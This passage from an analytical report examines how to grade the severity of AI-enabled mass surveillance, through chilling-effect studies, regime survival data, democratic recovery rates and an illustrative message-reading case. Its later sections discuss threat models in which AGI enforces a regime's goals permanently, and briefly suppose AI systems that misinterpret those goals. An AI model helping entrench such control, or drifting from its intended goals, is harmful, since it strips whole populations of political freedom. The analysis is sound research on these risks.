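Recent protests suggest that surveillance changes who takes part as well as how many. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026), a January report for the Vienna research institute oiip, examined Turkey, Serbia and Georgia. Protest continued in all three countries, but protesters hid their identities, split into smaller groups and chose carefully when to be seen. Younger people sustained a disproportionate share of the protests, while people with more to lose withdrew or took precautions. If students replace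 teachers and civil servants one for one, a headcount shows no loss, even though whole groups have stopped taking part.

In *Chilling Effects*, Schneier and Penney (2026) give American examples of people resisting the pressure to keep quiet, including the citizen mobilisation in Minnesota and the No Kings rallies. They add that such resistance would have to become normal to limit the danger over the long term.

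### Effects that outlast the surveillance

The best evidence on how long the effects last comes from East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, relied on a vast network of informers. The density of informers varied between regions, partly for administrative reasons. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) uses this variation to compare places on either side of administrative borders, which were otherwise likely to be similar. Where the Stasi had used more informers, people still had less trust in each other and in institutions after German reunification, as well as lower incomes and more unemployment.

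In a 2016 version of the study, Lichter and colleagues also found less social activity after reunification in the more heavily watched counties, and more people moving away throughout the 1990s and 2000s. By then the Stasi no longer existed, so an analyst who stops counting when a surveillance programme closes could miss much of the harm. In the message-reading case, ten years of surveillance reduced participation by 5 million participant-years. If participation then took twenty years to recover at a steady pace, another 5 million would be lost.

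It is unclear whether an AI system would have such lasting effects. East Germans had good reason to distrust each other, because the informers were often colleagues and neighbours. A program that reads messages doesn't require anyone to betray a friend, and Xu found that digital surveillance damaged trust less than surveillance by human agents. The Stasi study also compares heavily watched places with less heavily watched ones, so it cannot show how East Germany would have differed if the Stasi had watched nobody.

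The studies of the Snowden leaks have the opposite weakness, because they measure the response to a burst of news. People may relax once the news fades, even though the surveillance continues. In the message-reading case, each obstructed protest would remind people that officials were reading their messages. With these reminders, an effect that lasted a few months in 2013 might last as long as the programme ran, but nobody has measured this directly. Any severity assessment should therefore state the duration separately from the yearly loss, so that readers can substitute their own estimate of the duration.

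### Moving elsewhere and losing the baseline

A fall in sensitive searches on Google may only mean that people took those searches to other services. After the leaks, some people switched to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, and others to Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. Marthews and Tucker considered this change too small to matter much, since DuckDuckGo had only 0.4% of Google's traffic by the end of 2013. But even a rival that small could absorb the whole fall. If sensitive terms make up 1% of all searches, a 10% fall in them is only 0.1% of searches.

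People may also switch to talking face to face. The Week's *Poll* reported a Pew Research Center survey in which 86% of Americans were willing to discuss the NSA story in person, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about it there. Pew did not ask the same question before the leaks, so some of this gap may be ordinary reluctance to argue online. A critic who leaves a group chat with 5,000 members and talks to five friends in person is still speaking, but has lost almost the entire audience.

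Asking people whether they have changed their behaviour tends to produce high figures. In a 2013 survey by PEN, an American writers' organisation, 28% of the members who responded said they had censored themselves because of the leaks. In a Swiss survey that Festic and colleagues cite, 20% to 45% of internet users reported holding back, depending on the activity. These figures are shares of people who held back at least once, so they do not contradict a 10% fall in searches. Entering them in the formula as the proportional fall would overstate the loss, because somebody who drops one post in a year has not stopped taking part in politics.

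Deterrence is hardest to measure when a government watches everyone at once. Penney could not find a true control group for the Wikipedia study because the NSA's surveillance potentially affected every internet user. Karpa could compare people who had read a reminder with people who had not, but nobody in Kazakhstan was free of surveillance. Kazakh law requires people to register their SIM cards with an identity document, and the survey paid participants through their phone numbers, so even those who saw no reminder may have wondered who would read their answers. The experiment measured the effect of one more reminder, which is probably much smaller than the effect of living under surveillance.

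Without a fixed baseline, researchers gradually stop counting earlier losses. In the message-reading case, participation falls from 4% to 3%. Ten years later, a researcher might take 3% as normal and record a further drop to 2.7% as a fall of 10%, although the fall from the original 4% is 32.5%. One remedy is to measure participation before a programme starts. Another is to introduce the programme in some regions earlier than others, as China did with the systems that Xu studied, but a government that wants to silence its opponents has little reason to help with either.

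### Why a sum of lost acts can mislead

Even with perfect data, the formula gives every lost act the same weight. Someone who decides not to sign a petition counts for as much as someone who decides not to found a party.

If surveillance deters an organiser who would have brought 1,000 people onto the streets, they all stay at home too, although none of them is afraid and most never learn that anyone had planned a march. A survey about fear would count one deterred person, even though the march lost 1,001. The Zimbabwean activist who retreated to a circle of friends had this kind of effect on people no interviewer would think to ask.

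It seems better to report separate totals for people who stop reading, speaking, taking part and organising than to combine them into one weighted total. There is no good evidence for any particular weight, such as counting one organiser as equal to a thousand readers, and the choice would largely determine the result. When the question is whether a country still has an opposition, the number who stop organising seems the best one to look at first.

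Weights also would not account for the fact that people often act only if enough others do. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this with a crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, another will join once one person has started, another once two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter now needs two, only the first person riots, so a slight increase in one person's caution removes 99 participants.

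Movements can have a similar tipping point, a size below which they collapse. With too few members, a movement can't fill a square, pay its lawyers or replace leaders who drop out. To see how this affects severity, suppose the 2 million participants in the message-reading case belong to 100 movements of 20,000 people, and each movement needs 16,000 to survive. These numbers are also illustrative.

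| Fall in participation | Participants lost each year | Size of each movement | Movements that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200,000 | 18,000 | 100 |
| 19% | 380,000 | 16,200 | 100 |
| 21% | 420,000 | 15,800 | 0 |
| 25% | 500,000 | 15,000 | 0 |

If participation falls by 21% rather than 19%, the number of lost participants is only about a tenth higher, but every movement in the country collapses. The available estimates of the fall lie on both sides of this threshold. Every movement survives the 10% fall that the Wikipedia and search studies suggest, but none survives the assumed 25% fall, which leaves 1.5 million people in movements too small to last. Once all the movements have collapsed, more surveillance raises the number of lost participants without destroying any more movements.

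Real movements differ in size, which makes the change less abrupt. If the 100 movements ranged evenly from 12,000 to 28,000 people, 75 would be large enough to survive without surveillance, and about 42 would survive a 25% fall in participation. The country would still lose 500,000 participants, but it would lose 33 movements instead of all of them.

Officials who read messages can also concentrate on deterring people from a particular movement, because they can see which one threatens them and how close it is to collapse. To push a movement of 20,000 below 16,000, they need to frighten off only 4,001 people, or a handful of organisers whom those people would have followed. The formula would put the yearly loss at 4,001 participants, less than a hundredth of the 500,000 in the original calculation, even if that movement was the only serious challenge to the government. A severity assessment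 therefore needs to report, next to the total, whether any movement able to challenge the government can still reach the size it needs.

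## Measuring how far surveillance keeps a government in power

Officials who can break up every movement before it grows large enough to threaten them will probably stay in power longer. This entrenchment, a fall in the chance that a ruling group loses power, also harms people whom surveillance never deterred, since they may want a different government one day. An analyst can measure it through the exit rate, the yearly probability that a regime ends.

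### From an exit rate to years of rule

If the exit rate stays at h every year, a regime lasts 1/h years on average. Its chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t, because it has to get through each year in turn.

Suppose authoritarian rule has taken hold in the message-reading case, and reading everyone's messages cuts the annual exit rate from 5% to 2%. Both rates are illustrative. The regime's average duration rises from 20 years to 50, and its chance of lasting 50 years rises from about 8% to 36%. For 50 million residents, the 30 extra years amount to 1.5 billion person-years under rulers who would otherwise have lost power.

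This total of 1.5 billion is 300 times the 5 million participant-years that deterrence removed over ten years, but the units differ because the 1.5 billion counts every resident, including infants and people who support the government. An analyst should report the two totals separately, and neither yet has an equivalent in deaths or money.

More than half of the 1.5 billion person-years come after the first 50 years. Over those 50 years, the lower exit rate raises the regime's expected time in power from about 18.5 years to 31.8, a gain of roughly 670 million person-years. An assessment limited to that period would omit the other 830 million, which come later, when the technology, the rulers and the size of the population could all be different.

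The same cut in the exit rate adds far more years of rule when the starting rate is low, meaning the regime was already hard to remove. Lowering the rate from 13% to 10% also removes three percentage points, but it adds only 2.3 years of rule, or about 115 million person-years.

### How long autocracies have lasted

An analyst can take realistic starting rates from the historical record. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records when and how 280 autocratic regimes began and ended between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, written or not, that determine who can lead and who influences policy. Iran had four leaders between 1925 and 2010 but, by this definition, only two regimes, a monarchy and then a theocracy.

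How long autocracy lasts depends heavily on what the analyst is timing.

| What the analyst times | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| One leader's time in power | About 7 years (average) |
| One regime | 14 years (median) |
| An unbroken period without democracy | 23 or 28 years (median), depending on the dataset |

How long regimes last also varies by type. About 2% of monarchies ended each year, compared with about 13% of military regimes. The median duration was 8 years for military regimes and personalist ones, in which a single leader decides policy without much restraint from a party or the army.

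A constant exit rate of 5% a year gives a median duration of about 14 years, which matches the historical record. The message-reading case therefore starts out as durable as an ordinary autocracy, and the assumed cut in the exit rate makes it as durable as a monarchy. That is a very large change to attribute to one technology, and the 2% rate for monarchies is based on only 19 monarchies.

It is unclear when the message-reading government would enter such a dataset. Geddes and colleagues count an elected government as autocratic from the date it changes the rules, or takes some action such as arresting opposition politicians, in a way that limits competition in later elections. Officials who quietly obstruct every campaign would limit competition just as effectively, but there would be no arrest or new law whose date a researcher could record.

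### Why exit rates are not constant

Exit rates can fall as regimes age even if no regime becomes stronger. For example, if half of a group of new regimes have an annual exit rate of 13% and the other half have a rate of 2%, the average in the first year is 7.5%. After 20 years, nearly all the fragile regimes have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 3%. If the survivors had bought surveillance systems in the meantime, a careless analyst might attribute the whole fall to the technology.

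Exit rates also differ between periods. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that the typical dictatorship ruled for about a decade between 1946 and 2000, and for almost 25 years since then. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, an article for general readers by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, links this change to the spread of digital tools. Technology is unlikely to explain all of it, because the later period ends in 2017, and a regime that had ruled for 25 years by then had come to power before those tools were widespread. Military regimes, which fall more often than other kinds, had also become rarer since the 1980s.

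When the exit rate changes from year to year, the chance of survival is the product of (1 − h) for each year, using that year's rate. This makes it easy to test how much the gain depends on surveillance continuing to work. If the rate in the message-reading case drops to 2% for ten years and then returns to 5%, perhaps because opponents learn to avoid the system, the average duration is 25.5 years. The gain falls to about 270 million person-years, less than a fifth of the original 1.5 billion.

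### Facial recognition and unrest in China

There is good evidence that AI helps a government control unrest, although controlling unrest is not the same as staying in power. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI by the police and other public security agencies. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people. The researchers compared these purchases with news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

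Police bought more AI after unrest in their prefecture, an administrative area below a province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Some other local change could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather to predict unrest, as Ritter and Conrad had done with rain. They combined 18 weather measurements with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. Unrest predicted this way also increased purchases, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

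They then tested whether the AI reduced unrest by measuring how strongly each place responded to weather that makes unrest more likely. Simply comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading, because the police buy most where they face most trouble. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. When the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference.

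AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no clear difference either. This counts against the idea that modern, well-run local governments simply have both more AI and less unrest. The evidence is still imperfect because the amount of police AI, unlike the weather, is not close to random. Two of the four versions of the main estimate are statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

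The larger difficulty is that the study includes no government that lost power. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, so nobody can estimate from these data how much facial recognition lowers its chance of losing power. Beraja and colleagues argue that political control and innovation reinforce each other, though they do not claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI. Firms that won police contracts after unrest developed more software, including for commercial customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. One government's purchases could therefore help keep other governments in power.

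### Digital repression and regime survival

Frantz and colleagues studied regime survival directly, using an index of digital repression that they built from expert ratings of six practices, including monitoring social media, filtering the internet and shutting it down. Between 2001 and 2017, 41 of the autocracies in their sample collapsed for reasons other than foreign invasion, a rate of about 3.7% a year.

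Regimes that scored one unit higher on the index had an exit rate about 1.3 percentage points lower, roughly a third of the average rate. Frantz and colleagues also tested whether a regime became less likely to lose power after increasing its own digital repression, but the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The difference between regimes also lost its statistical significance under two other common methods.

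One explanation is that stable regimes acquire more surveillance. A government with money, loyal officials and a strong party can build a large monitoring system, but would probably have lasted without one. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for income, technical capacity and the type of regime, but they could not adjust for everything that makes a government durable. Following each regime over time removes its permanent advantages from the comparison, and the benefit of surveillance then disappears.

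That second result could be too pessimistic. With only 41 collapses, a real effect is easy to miss. Rulers also tend to increase surveillance when they feel threatened, as the Chinese police did after unrest, so the danger that prompted the surveillance may hide any protection it gives them. Dragu and Lupu likewise note in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) that governments decide how much to spend on preventive repression according to the opposition they expect.

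In the message-reading case, these estimates give much smaller totals than the assumed cut does. Each row below starts from an exit rate of 5%.

| Assumed effect of surveillance | New exit rate | Average duration | Extra person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as when Frantz and colleagues followed regimes over time | 5% | 20 years | 0 |
| Full illustrative cut, but for ten years only | 2%, then 5% | 25.5 years | 270 million |
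| 1.3 percentage points, the difference between regimes | 3.7% | 27 years | 350 million |
| The same difference as a proportion, about 35% | 3.2% | 31 years | 540 million |
| Full illustrative cut, permanently | 2% | 50 years | 1.5 billion |

Reading every private message might well raise a government's score on the index by more than one unit. If the effect stayed proportional, a cut of three percentage points would require a rise of about 2.3 units, nearly three standard deviations. Few governments have changed that much, so the estimate would be an extrapolation.

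Data from before 2018 may also understate what AI can do. Close surveillance used to require an enormous workforce. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues cite an estimate of one East German spy for every 66 citizens, compared with one for every 5,090 in Iraq under Saddam Hussein. At the East German ratio, the country in the message-reading case would need about 760,000 spies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) says that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of state surveillance. If expense held most dictators back, their record shows how long regimes last with patchy surveillance and is a poor guide to what happens when a government can afford to watch everyone.

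Labour still matters, however. According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), Han Zhang argues that information alone does not prevent protest. Rulers still need local police and neighbourhood workers to act on it, and they have historically had trouble checking whether these people were doing their jobs. A message-reading system could identify every organiser in a city but do little to prevent protest if nobody went to stop them.

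### Fewer protests need not mean longer rule

A fall in protests does not reliably show that surveillance is keeping a government in power. Frantz and colleagues found that when a regime raised its digital repression by one unit, the chance of at least one protest in a year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58%. Yet similar increases had no measurable effect on the regime's chance of collapse. This may be partly because collapses are much rarer than protests, which makes an effect on them harder to detect. But most protests never threaten a government, so preventing them may do little to keep it in power.

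China's protests against pandemic lockdowns in 2022 show that the reverse is also possible. They broke out despite one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems, and the government announced a sweeping easing of restrictions on 7 December. As *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* recounts, the authorities also detained or pressured some of the participants. The protesters got much of the policy change they wanted, and the regime survived. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* adds that Chinese people still protest over unpaid wages, land seizures and local corruption.

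Small protests can help rulers by revealing which local officials are causing anger. Chinese censors often leave complaints about local corruption online for this reason. A government that frightened everyone into silence would lose this information, although it could probably get it back by reading private messages.

### What monitoring does to each way a regime can end

An exit rate is the sum of the rates for each way of losing power. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues count 44 autocracies that fell between 2000 and 2017, of which 19 lost elections and 10 fell to protests. Coups accounted for about 9% of exits. The table divides the illustrative 5% exit rate in the same proportions.

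| How the regime ends | Share of exits | Part of a 5% exit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Election | 43% | 2.2 points |
| Protest | 23% | 1.1 points |
| Coup | About 9% | 0.5 points |
| Other, such as insurgency, invasion or a change of rules by insiders | About 25% | 1.2 points |

If surveillance prevented every exit through protest, the rate would fall only to 3.9%, for an average duration of 26 years. To lower the rate to 2% without affecting coups or the other causes, surveillance would have to prevent about nine in ten exits through protests and elections combined. If it reduced exits through protest by a quarter, a figure borrowed from the estimate for police AI and unrest in China, and did nothing else, the average duration would rise by 1.2 years, or 60 million person-years.

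Elections therefore matter more than protests in this calculation, although the two are hard to separate because many of the elections followed mass protests. The message-reading case is especially worrying because officials who know the opposition's strategy, donors and private disagreements could keep winning without cancelling elections or stuffing ballot boxes. No study has measured how much such knowledge reduces a government's chance of defeat.

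Coups are a different problem for rulers than protests, because the plotters come from inside the government. Of the 198 autocracies that fell between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third and protests ended 16%. If coups became common again, watching the public would protect a regime less than one would expect from recent figures.

Yoo and Moon note in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (2025) that insiders still remove most authoritarian leaders. This is compatible with the small share of regimes that end in coups, since plotters often replace the leader but keep the same group in charge. A regime survives its dictator's fall about half the time. Surveillance that protects a dictator from colleagues may therefore do little to lower the rate at which regimes end, since the regime might have survived anyway.

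Rulers can use the same tools on their own ministers and generals, which should make plots harder to organise. But the officials who run the system can also read the ruler's messages and find out which generals are unhappy, so the system may protect the ruler from almost everyone except its operators. Automation reduces the number of people who must stay loyal but gives each of them more power.

Some regimes end because their leaders negotiate a way out. Military governments do this more often than personalist dictators, who have good reason to stay in power, since 69% of them face exile, prison or death after losing it. Surveillance could make these dictators more confident of keeping power, and so less willing to negotiate. It would protect them much less against a foreign army.

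How a regime ends also affects what replaces it. In Geddes and colleagues' data, nearly three-quarters of exits through elections or rule changes by insiders led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five exits through coups, uprisings, insurgencies or invasions. These comparisons do not account for other differences between the countries. Still, if a government used surveillance to prevent defeat at the polls but remained vulnerable to a coup, its eventual fall would be less likely to restore political freedom.

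New rulers could also keep the surveillance system. More than half of the autocracies that fell between 1946 and 2010 gave way to another autocracy. Suppose half of all exits in the message-reading case lead to another autocracy, and each new regime inherits the system and the exit rate that comes with it. Surveillance then raises the average period of unbroken autocracy from 40 years to 100. This adds 3 billion person-years, twice as many as an analyst would find by counting only until the first rulers fell.

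## When a loss of political freedom counts as irreversible

Even a century of unbroken autocracy ends, and whether a harm can end matters under safety rules. OpenAI's framework covers a slow harm only if no feasible remedy exists, and Meta's definition of a catastrophe mentions effects that may be irreversible. People use "irreversible" in at least four ways, and the message-reading case fits some of them much better than others.

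### Four meanings of irreversible

In the weakest sense, a loss is irreversible if nobody can restore the victims to their earlier position. A woman who abandons a plan to found a party at 30 and is free to try again at 45 has lost fifteen years of political life that no court can return. Human-rights assessments use a version of this test. The message-reading case meets it almost at once, but so does a single wrongful imprisonment, so the test does little to distinguish catastrophes from lesser harms.

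An analyst can instead set a time limit and call a loss irreversible if institutions take longer than that to recover. Suppose the programme runs for 10 years and political participation takes another 20 to return. The recovery time, counted from the loss until freedom is restored, is 30 years, so the loss is irreversible under a 25-year limit but not under a 50-year one.

A loss can also count as irreversible if the people who suffer it cannot undo it themselves. This test depends more on their power than on how long the loss lasts. The message-reading case comes close to meeting it because officials can obstruct any campaign against the programme, even though a mutiny in the security services could end the programme next year.

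In the strictest sense, a loss of political freedom is irreversible if nobody will ever reverse it. Researchers who study this possibility call it lock-in, and they usually define it slightly less strictly. One definition collected in *What is lock-in?* requires only that a feature of the world will very probably last for a very long time.

| Meaning of irreversible | Message-reading case |
|---|---|
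| Nobody can restore the victims to their former position | Yes, almost from the start |
| Institutions take longer than a set number of years to recover | Yes at 25 years, no at 50 (illustrative) |
| The people affected cannot reverse it themselves | Very nearly, while the system works |
| Nobody will ever reverse it | Nothing in the case establishes this |

OpenAI's phrase "no feasible remedy" doesn't specify who must be able to provide the remedy. The message-reading case probably qualifies if only the victims count, but probably doesn't if anyone counts, including foreign governments and rebellious generals.

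### How often lost freedom returns

The fullest record comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that uses expert ratings to score each country's elections and political freedoms from 0 to 1. *Episodes of regime transformation* (Maerz, Edgell and colleagues) uses these scores to identify 680 periods between 1900 and 2019 in which a country became substantially more or less democratic. A decline starts with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year and counts only if the total fall eventually reaches 0.10. Only about 32% of the periods produced a transition between democracy and autocracy, according to Our World in Data (2026).

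Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, counted how many declines turned into recoveries. The recovery had to be substantial as well, and to begin within five years of the end of the decline. They later named this pattern a U-turn. Of 204 completed declines between 1900 and 2022, 98 (48%) became U-turns. On average, the decline lasted 2.9 years, the country then stayed near its lowest level for 2.4, and recovery took another 3.7, nine years in all. In 91 of the 98 cases, the country ended at roughly its earlier level or above it.

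The published version of the study (2025), which uses data up to 2023, raised the count to 102 U-turns, or 52% of declines. In the most recent 30 years, the share was 73%.

These rates understate recovery in one way, because the five-year rule leaves out countries that recover later. Argentina had two military regimes that each lasted about seven years. After the 1966 coup, the gap between the end of the decline and the start of the recovery was exactly five years, so Nord and colleagues count a U-turn. After the 1976 coup, the gap was six years, so they don't count the return of elected government in 1983 as one.

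The rates also overstate recovery in another way, because they omit the 40 declines still under way at the end of 2022. If none of these turned round, the share of U-turns since the mid-1990s would fall from 70% to about 37%. Many U-turns also had little to do with democracy, since 54 of the 98 began in countries that were already autocracies.

V-Dem's January 2025 policy brief, *U-turns*, gives more useful figures for countries that start out democratic. Democracy broke down in roughly 80% of their declines, and about half of those countries recovered soon afterwards.

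Some of these countries count as recovered without fully regaining their earlier level. A country that falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and climbs back to 0.71 qualifies because the remaining gap is less than 0.10. This may partly explain why *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, an essay in the journal Logos, reaches the much gloomier conclusion that few if any backsliding countries have regained their earlier quality of democracy. Polish voters, for example, replaced the Law and Justice government in 2023, but *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) still places the country below its 2015 level.

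Recoveries may also be short. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) examined whether countries that returned to democracy after an authoritarian period kept their new level of democracy for five years. Most of those that recovered before 1994 did. Of the 21 later recoveries, five were too recent to judge and only two, in Mali and Malawi, lasted the five years. Both countries had stopped being democracies by the sixth year. The test is strict, since a country fails if its score drops by more than 0.05, half the change V-Dem treats as substantial, so failing doesn't necessarily mean a return to dictatorship.

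Bianchi and colleagues blame loyalists whom the old rulers left in office, and new leaders who keep the powers they inherit. A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also found that new leaders inherit unusually strong powers from the governments that weakened democracy. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema, whom a predecessor had jailed, won the presidency in 2021 on a promise to restore the rule of law. His government later introduced cybercrime legislation so intrusive that the US embassy warned American citizens about it. The *Democracy Report* now classes Zambia as an autocracy again.

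### Whether earlier recoveries are a fair guide

According to V-Dem, most recent U-turns depended on some mixture of independent courts, clean elections, broad opposition coalitions and mass protest. The message-reading programme threatens coalitions and protest most directly. For example, officials could approach the weakest partner in a coalition before its members had agreed on a candidate.

Longer declines also seem harder to reverse. In countries that recovered, the decline stopped after about four years on average and began to reverse after about six, roughly one electoral cycle. V-Dem reports that no democracy that broke down has regained its former level after declining for more than a decade, except possibly Bolivia. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, studied attempts to restore democracy between 1989 and 2023 and concluded that the length of a decline seems to matter more than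 its depth. A surveillance system that spoiled two elections in a row could therefore do much more damage than one that spoiled a single election.

In this ten-year pattern, the length of the decline may be a sign of rulers' strength more than a cause of it, because strong rulers can sustain a long decline and are also hard to remove. The pattern also concerns slow declines, not long dictatorships. Ghana began to democratise in 1992, more than ten years after the coup of 1981, but it is neither a U-turn nor a counterexample because it had lost its freedoms quickly and then stayed autocratic. Chong and Gradstein (2026), in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, used V-Dem data from 1900 to 2024 and found that autocracy's apparent advantage in durability largely disappears once they account for the changing mix of regimes over time.

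Hungary is a current test of the ten-year pattern. Its democracy declined from 2010 under Viktor Orbán, and V-Dem classed it as an autocracy from 2018. Orbán lost power after the April 2026 election, and Péter Magyar took office in May. In June, Szelényi (2026) warned in *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* that many loyalists still held their posts, including the president, Tamás Sulyok. By September, Carothers (2026) judged in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* that the new government was rebuilding democracy energetically, despite some stumbles. It is too early to know whether Hungary will regain its 2010 level of democracy. But voters removed a ruling party after 16 years, which is already more than the ten-year pattern would suggest.

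The rise in U-turns over the past 30 years is also mildly reassuring, because digital surveillance spread during the same period. But none of the countries that recovered is known to have had a system able to read and understand every private message. Suppose, for illustration, that half of broken democracies normally recover soon and such a system prevented half of those recoveries. The rate would then fall to a quarter, though the true effect could be smaller or much larger. The historical rate is therefore best used as an optimistic estimate for countries with such a system, but even a much lower rate would mean that some of them recover.

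### The argument that a regime could become permanent

The argument for lock-in starts from the fact that totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of life, have so far been short-lived. The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether they were bound to end quickly or whether the world had been lucky. In passages from a book chapter that he posted on the blog Econlib (2005), he argues that how long such a regime lasts depends mainly on succession. A founder may hold power until death, but the regime survives only if the next leader is just as committed to it.

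Foreign rivals make succession harder. A totalitarian state that shuts itself off completely will fall behind freer countries. If it stays open enough to keep up, its future leaders see how people live elsewhere and may lose faith in the system. Caplan therefore identified two dangers: technology that solves the succession problem, and a world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind. In a later Econlib post (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he acknowledged how much guesswork this involved.

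In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls a world that survives but can never escape a terrible condition an unrecoverable dystopia. On his account, such a world might be classed with human extinction because both would rule out nearly everything humanity might otherwise have achieved and leave no second chance. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from 80,000 Hours, discusses the enforced kind of dystopia, which a small group imposes on everyone else.

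Caplan and Ord leave open how any regime could keep to the same aims for so long. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) propose a mechanism based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. They list factors that have destabilised past institutions, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, and social or technological changes that favour new values. In their summary, they argue that AGI could remove such weaknesses by preserving a detailed record of a regime's values and running institutions that competently pursued those values for millions of years or more.

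Put together, the argument has five steps.

1. A regime uses surveillance to stop its own population from organising.
2. It replaces the soldiers, police and officials who might disobey with AI systems.
3. It gives those systems its goals, so the death of a leader no longer puts the goals at risk.
4. It stores many copies of the goals and repairs any copy that changes, as computers already do with damaged files.
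5. It comes to dominate the world, or at least enough of it that no rival can intervene.

The message-reading case involves only the first step. The country's officials still have to send human police to obstruct a march, its rulers will still grow old, and it has about 0.6% of the world's people.

### Why permanence is doubtful

Elites split, and surveillance gives a ruler little protection from the people who operate it. The second step, replacing human officials with machines, is meant to solve this problem, but the ruler would first have to get through a dangerous period in which the officials could see that they were about to be replaced.

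Foreign governments also have some influence. The European Union was still withholding €16 billion from Hungary in June 2026 over breaches of the rule of law, which gave the new government a strong reason to reform quickly. V-Dem finds that such pressure helps only when a country has strong domestic democratic forces, and the message-reading programme suppresses those forces. Bianchi and colleagues add that Western governments have cut their spending on democracy abroad, which exceeded $10 billion in 2015.

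Economic weakness can bring down a government even if it controls information well. V-Dem lists economic mismanagement and high-level corruption among the critical errors of aspiring autocrats who lose power before democracy breaks down. A regime with no rivals might survive long stagnation because no neighbour would overtake it, so the fifth step matters for the economy as well as for defence.

The AI systems could also fail. A system that wrongly flagged loyal generals as plotters might provoke the coup it was supposed to prevent. Over longer periods, the third step requires AI that correctly applies the goals of the regime's founders in situations they never imagined. If the AI misinterpreted those goals, it could undermine the founders' rule, or it could keep enforcing the misinterpretation. In the second case, people living under the system would still lack political freedom, so the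 possibility of error is a weaker objection to permanence than it first appears.

Claims about centuries are weaker still. A regime would need an exit rate of about 0.07% a year to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, roughly a thirtieth of the rate for monarchies in the historical data. No modern record is long enough to show whether that is possible. 80,000 Hours estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both this estimate and Caplan's 5% are informed guesses. *Democratising Risk* criticises research on existential risk more generally for treating technological development as if it were inevitable, and for relying on expected values where nobody knows the probabilities.

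The lock-in argument still holds as a warning about a world power with very advanced AI, but these objections make it a poor basis for grading one country's surveillance programme as permanent.

### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised a grid for grading outcomes without a death count. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), the grid places each outcome by its scope and severity.

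Scope has five levels: personal, local, global, trans-generational and pan-generational. Local harms affect a region or a distinct group. Trans-generational harms affect humanity for many generations, and pan-generational ones affect all or nearly all future generations. Severity has three levels. An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable, an endurable one is significant but doesn't completely ruin people's quality of life, and a crushing one causes "death or a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life".

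Because "crushing" includes a ruined life as well as a death, a permanent world dictatorship can fall in the same category as extinction. Grey and Segerie follow this reasoning when they list a stable totalitarian regime that cannot be removed among existential risks. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and their examples include AI surveillance that helps a government control hundreds of millions of people.

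The grid works less well within a single country. The pathogen that kills 10,000 people is local and crushing. The message-reading case is also local, although it affects far more people. It is probably endurable for most residents, who can still work, marry and raise children, and it becomes crushing only if the loss of political freedom is both drastic and permanent, so the pathogen ranks higher.

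The two levels of scope that take account of future generations apply only to humanity as a whole, so one country's loss of political freedom would still be graded as local even if it lasted 500 years. An analyst could fix this by grading the number of people affected and the duration separately, but would still have to judge whether losing political freedom drastically reduces someone's quality of life. *Democratising Risk* makes the related complaint that defining existential risk by lost value ties the field to one group's idea of what is valuable.

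### How the time horizon decides the ranking

Suppose the message-reading programme takes away the political freedom of all 50 million residents, either for 50 years or for ever, and the population stays the same. If every year counts equally, the 50-year loss is 2.5 billion person-years. The size of the permanent loss depends on where the analyst stops counting. The two losses are equal over 50 years, but the permanent loss is 20 times larger over 1,000 years and 20,000 times larger over a million years.

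Discounting has a similar effect because it gives each later year less weight. At a yearly discount rate of r, a 50-year loss is 1 − (1 + r)^−50 times as large as a permanent one.

| Yearly discount rate | 50-year loss (person-years) | Permanent loss (person-years) | 50-year loss as a share of the permanent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4 billion | 50 billion | 5% |
| 1% | 2.0 billion | 5 billion | 39% |
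| 3% | 1.3 billion | 1.7 billion | 77% |
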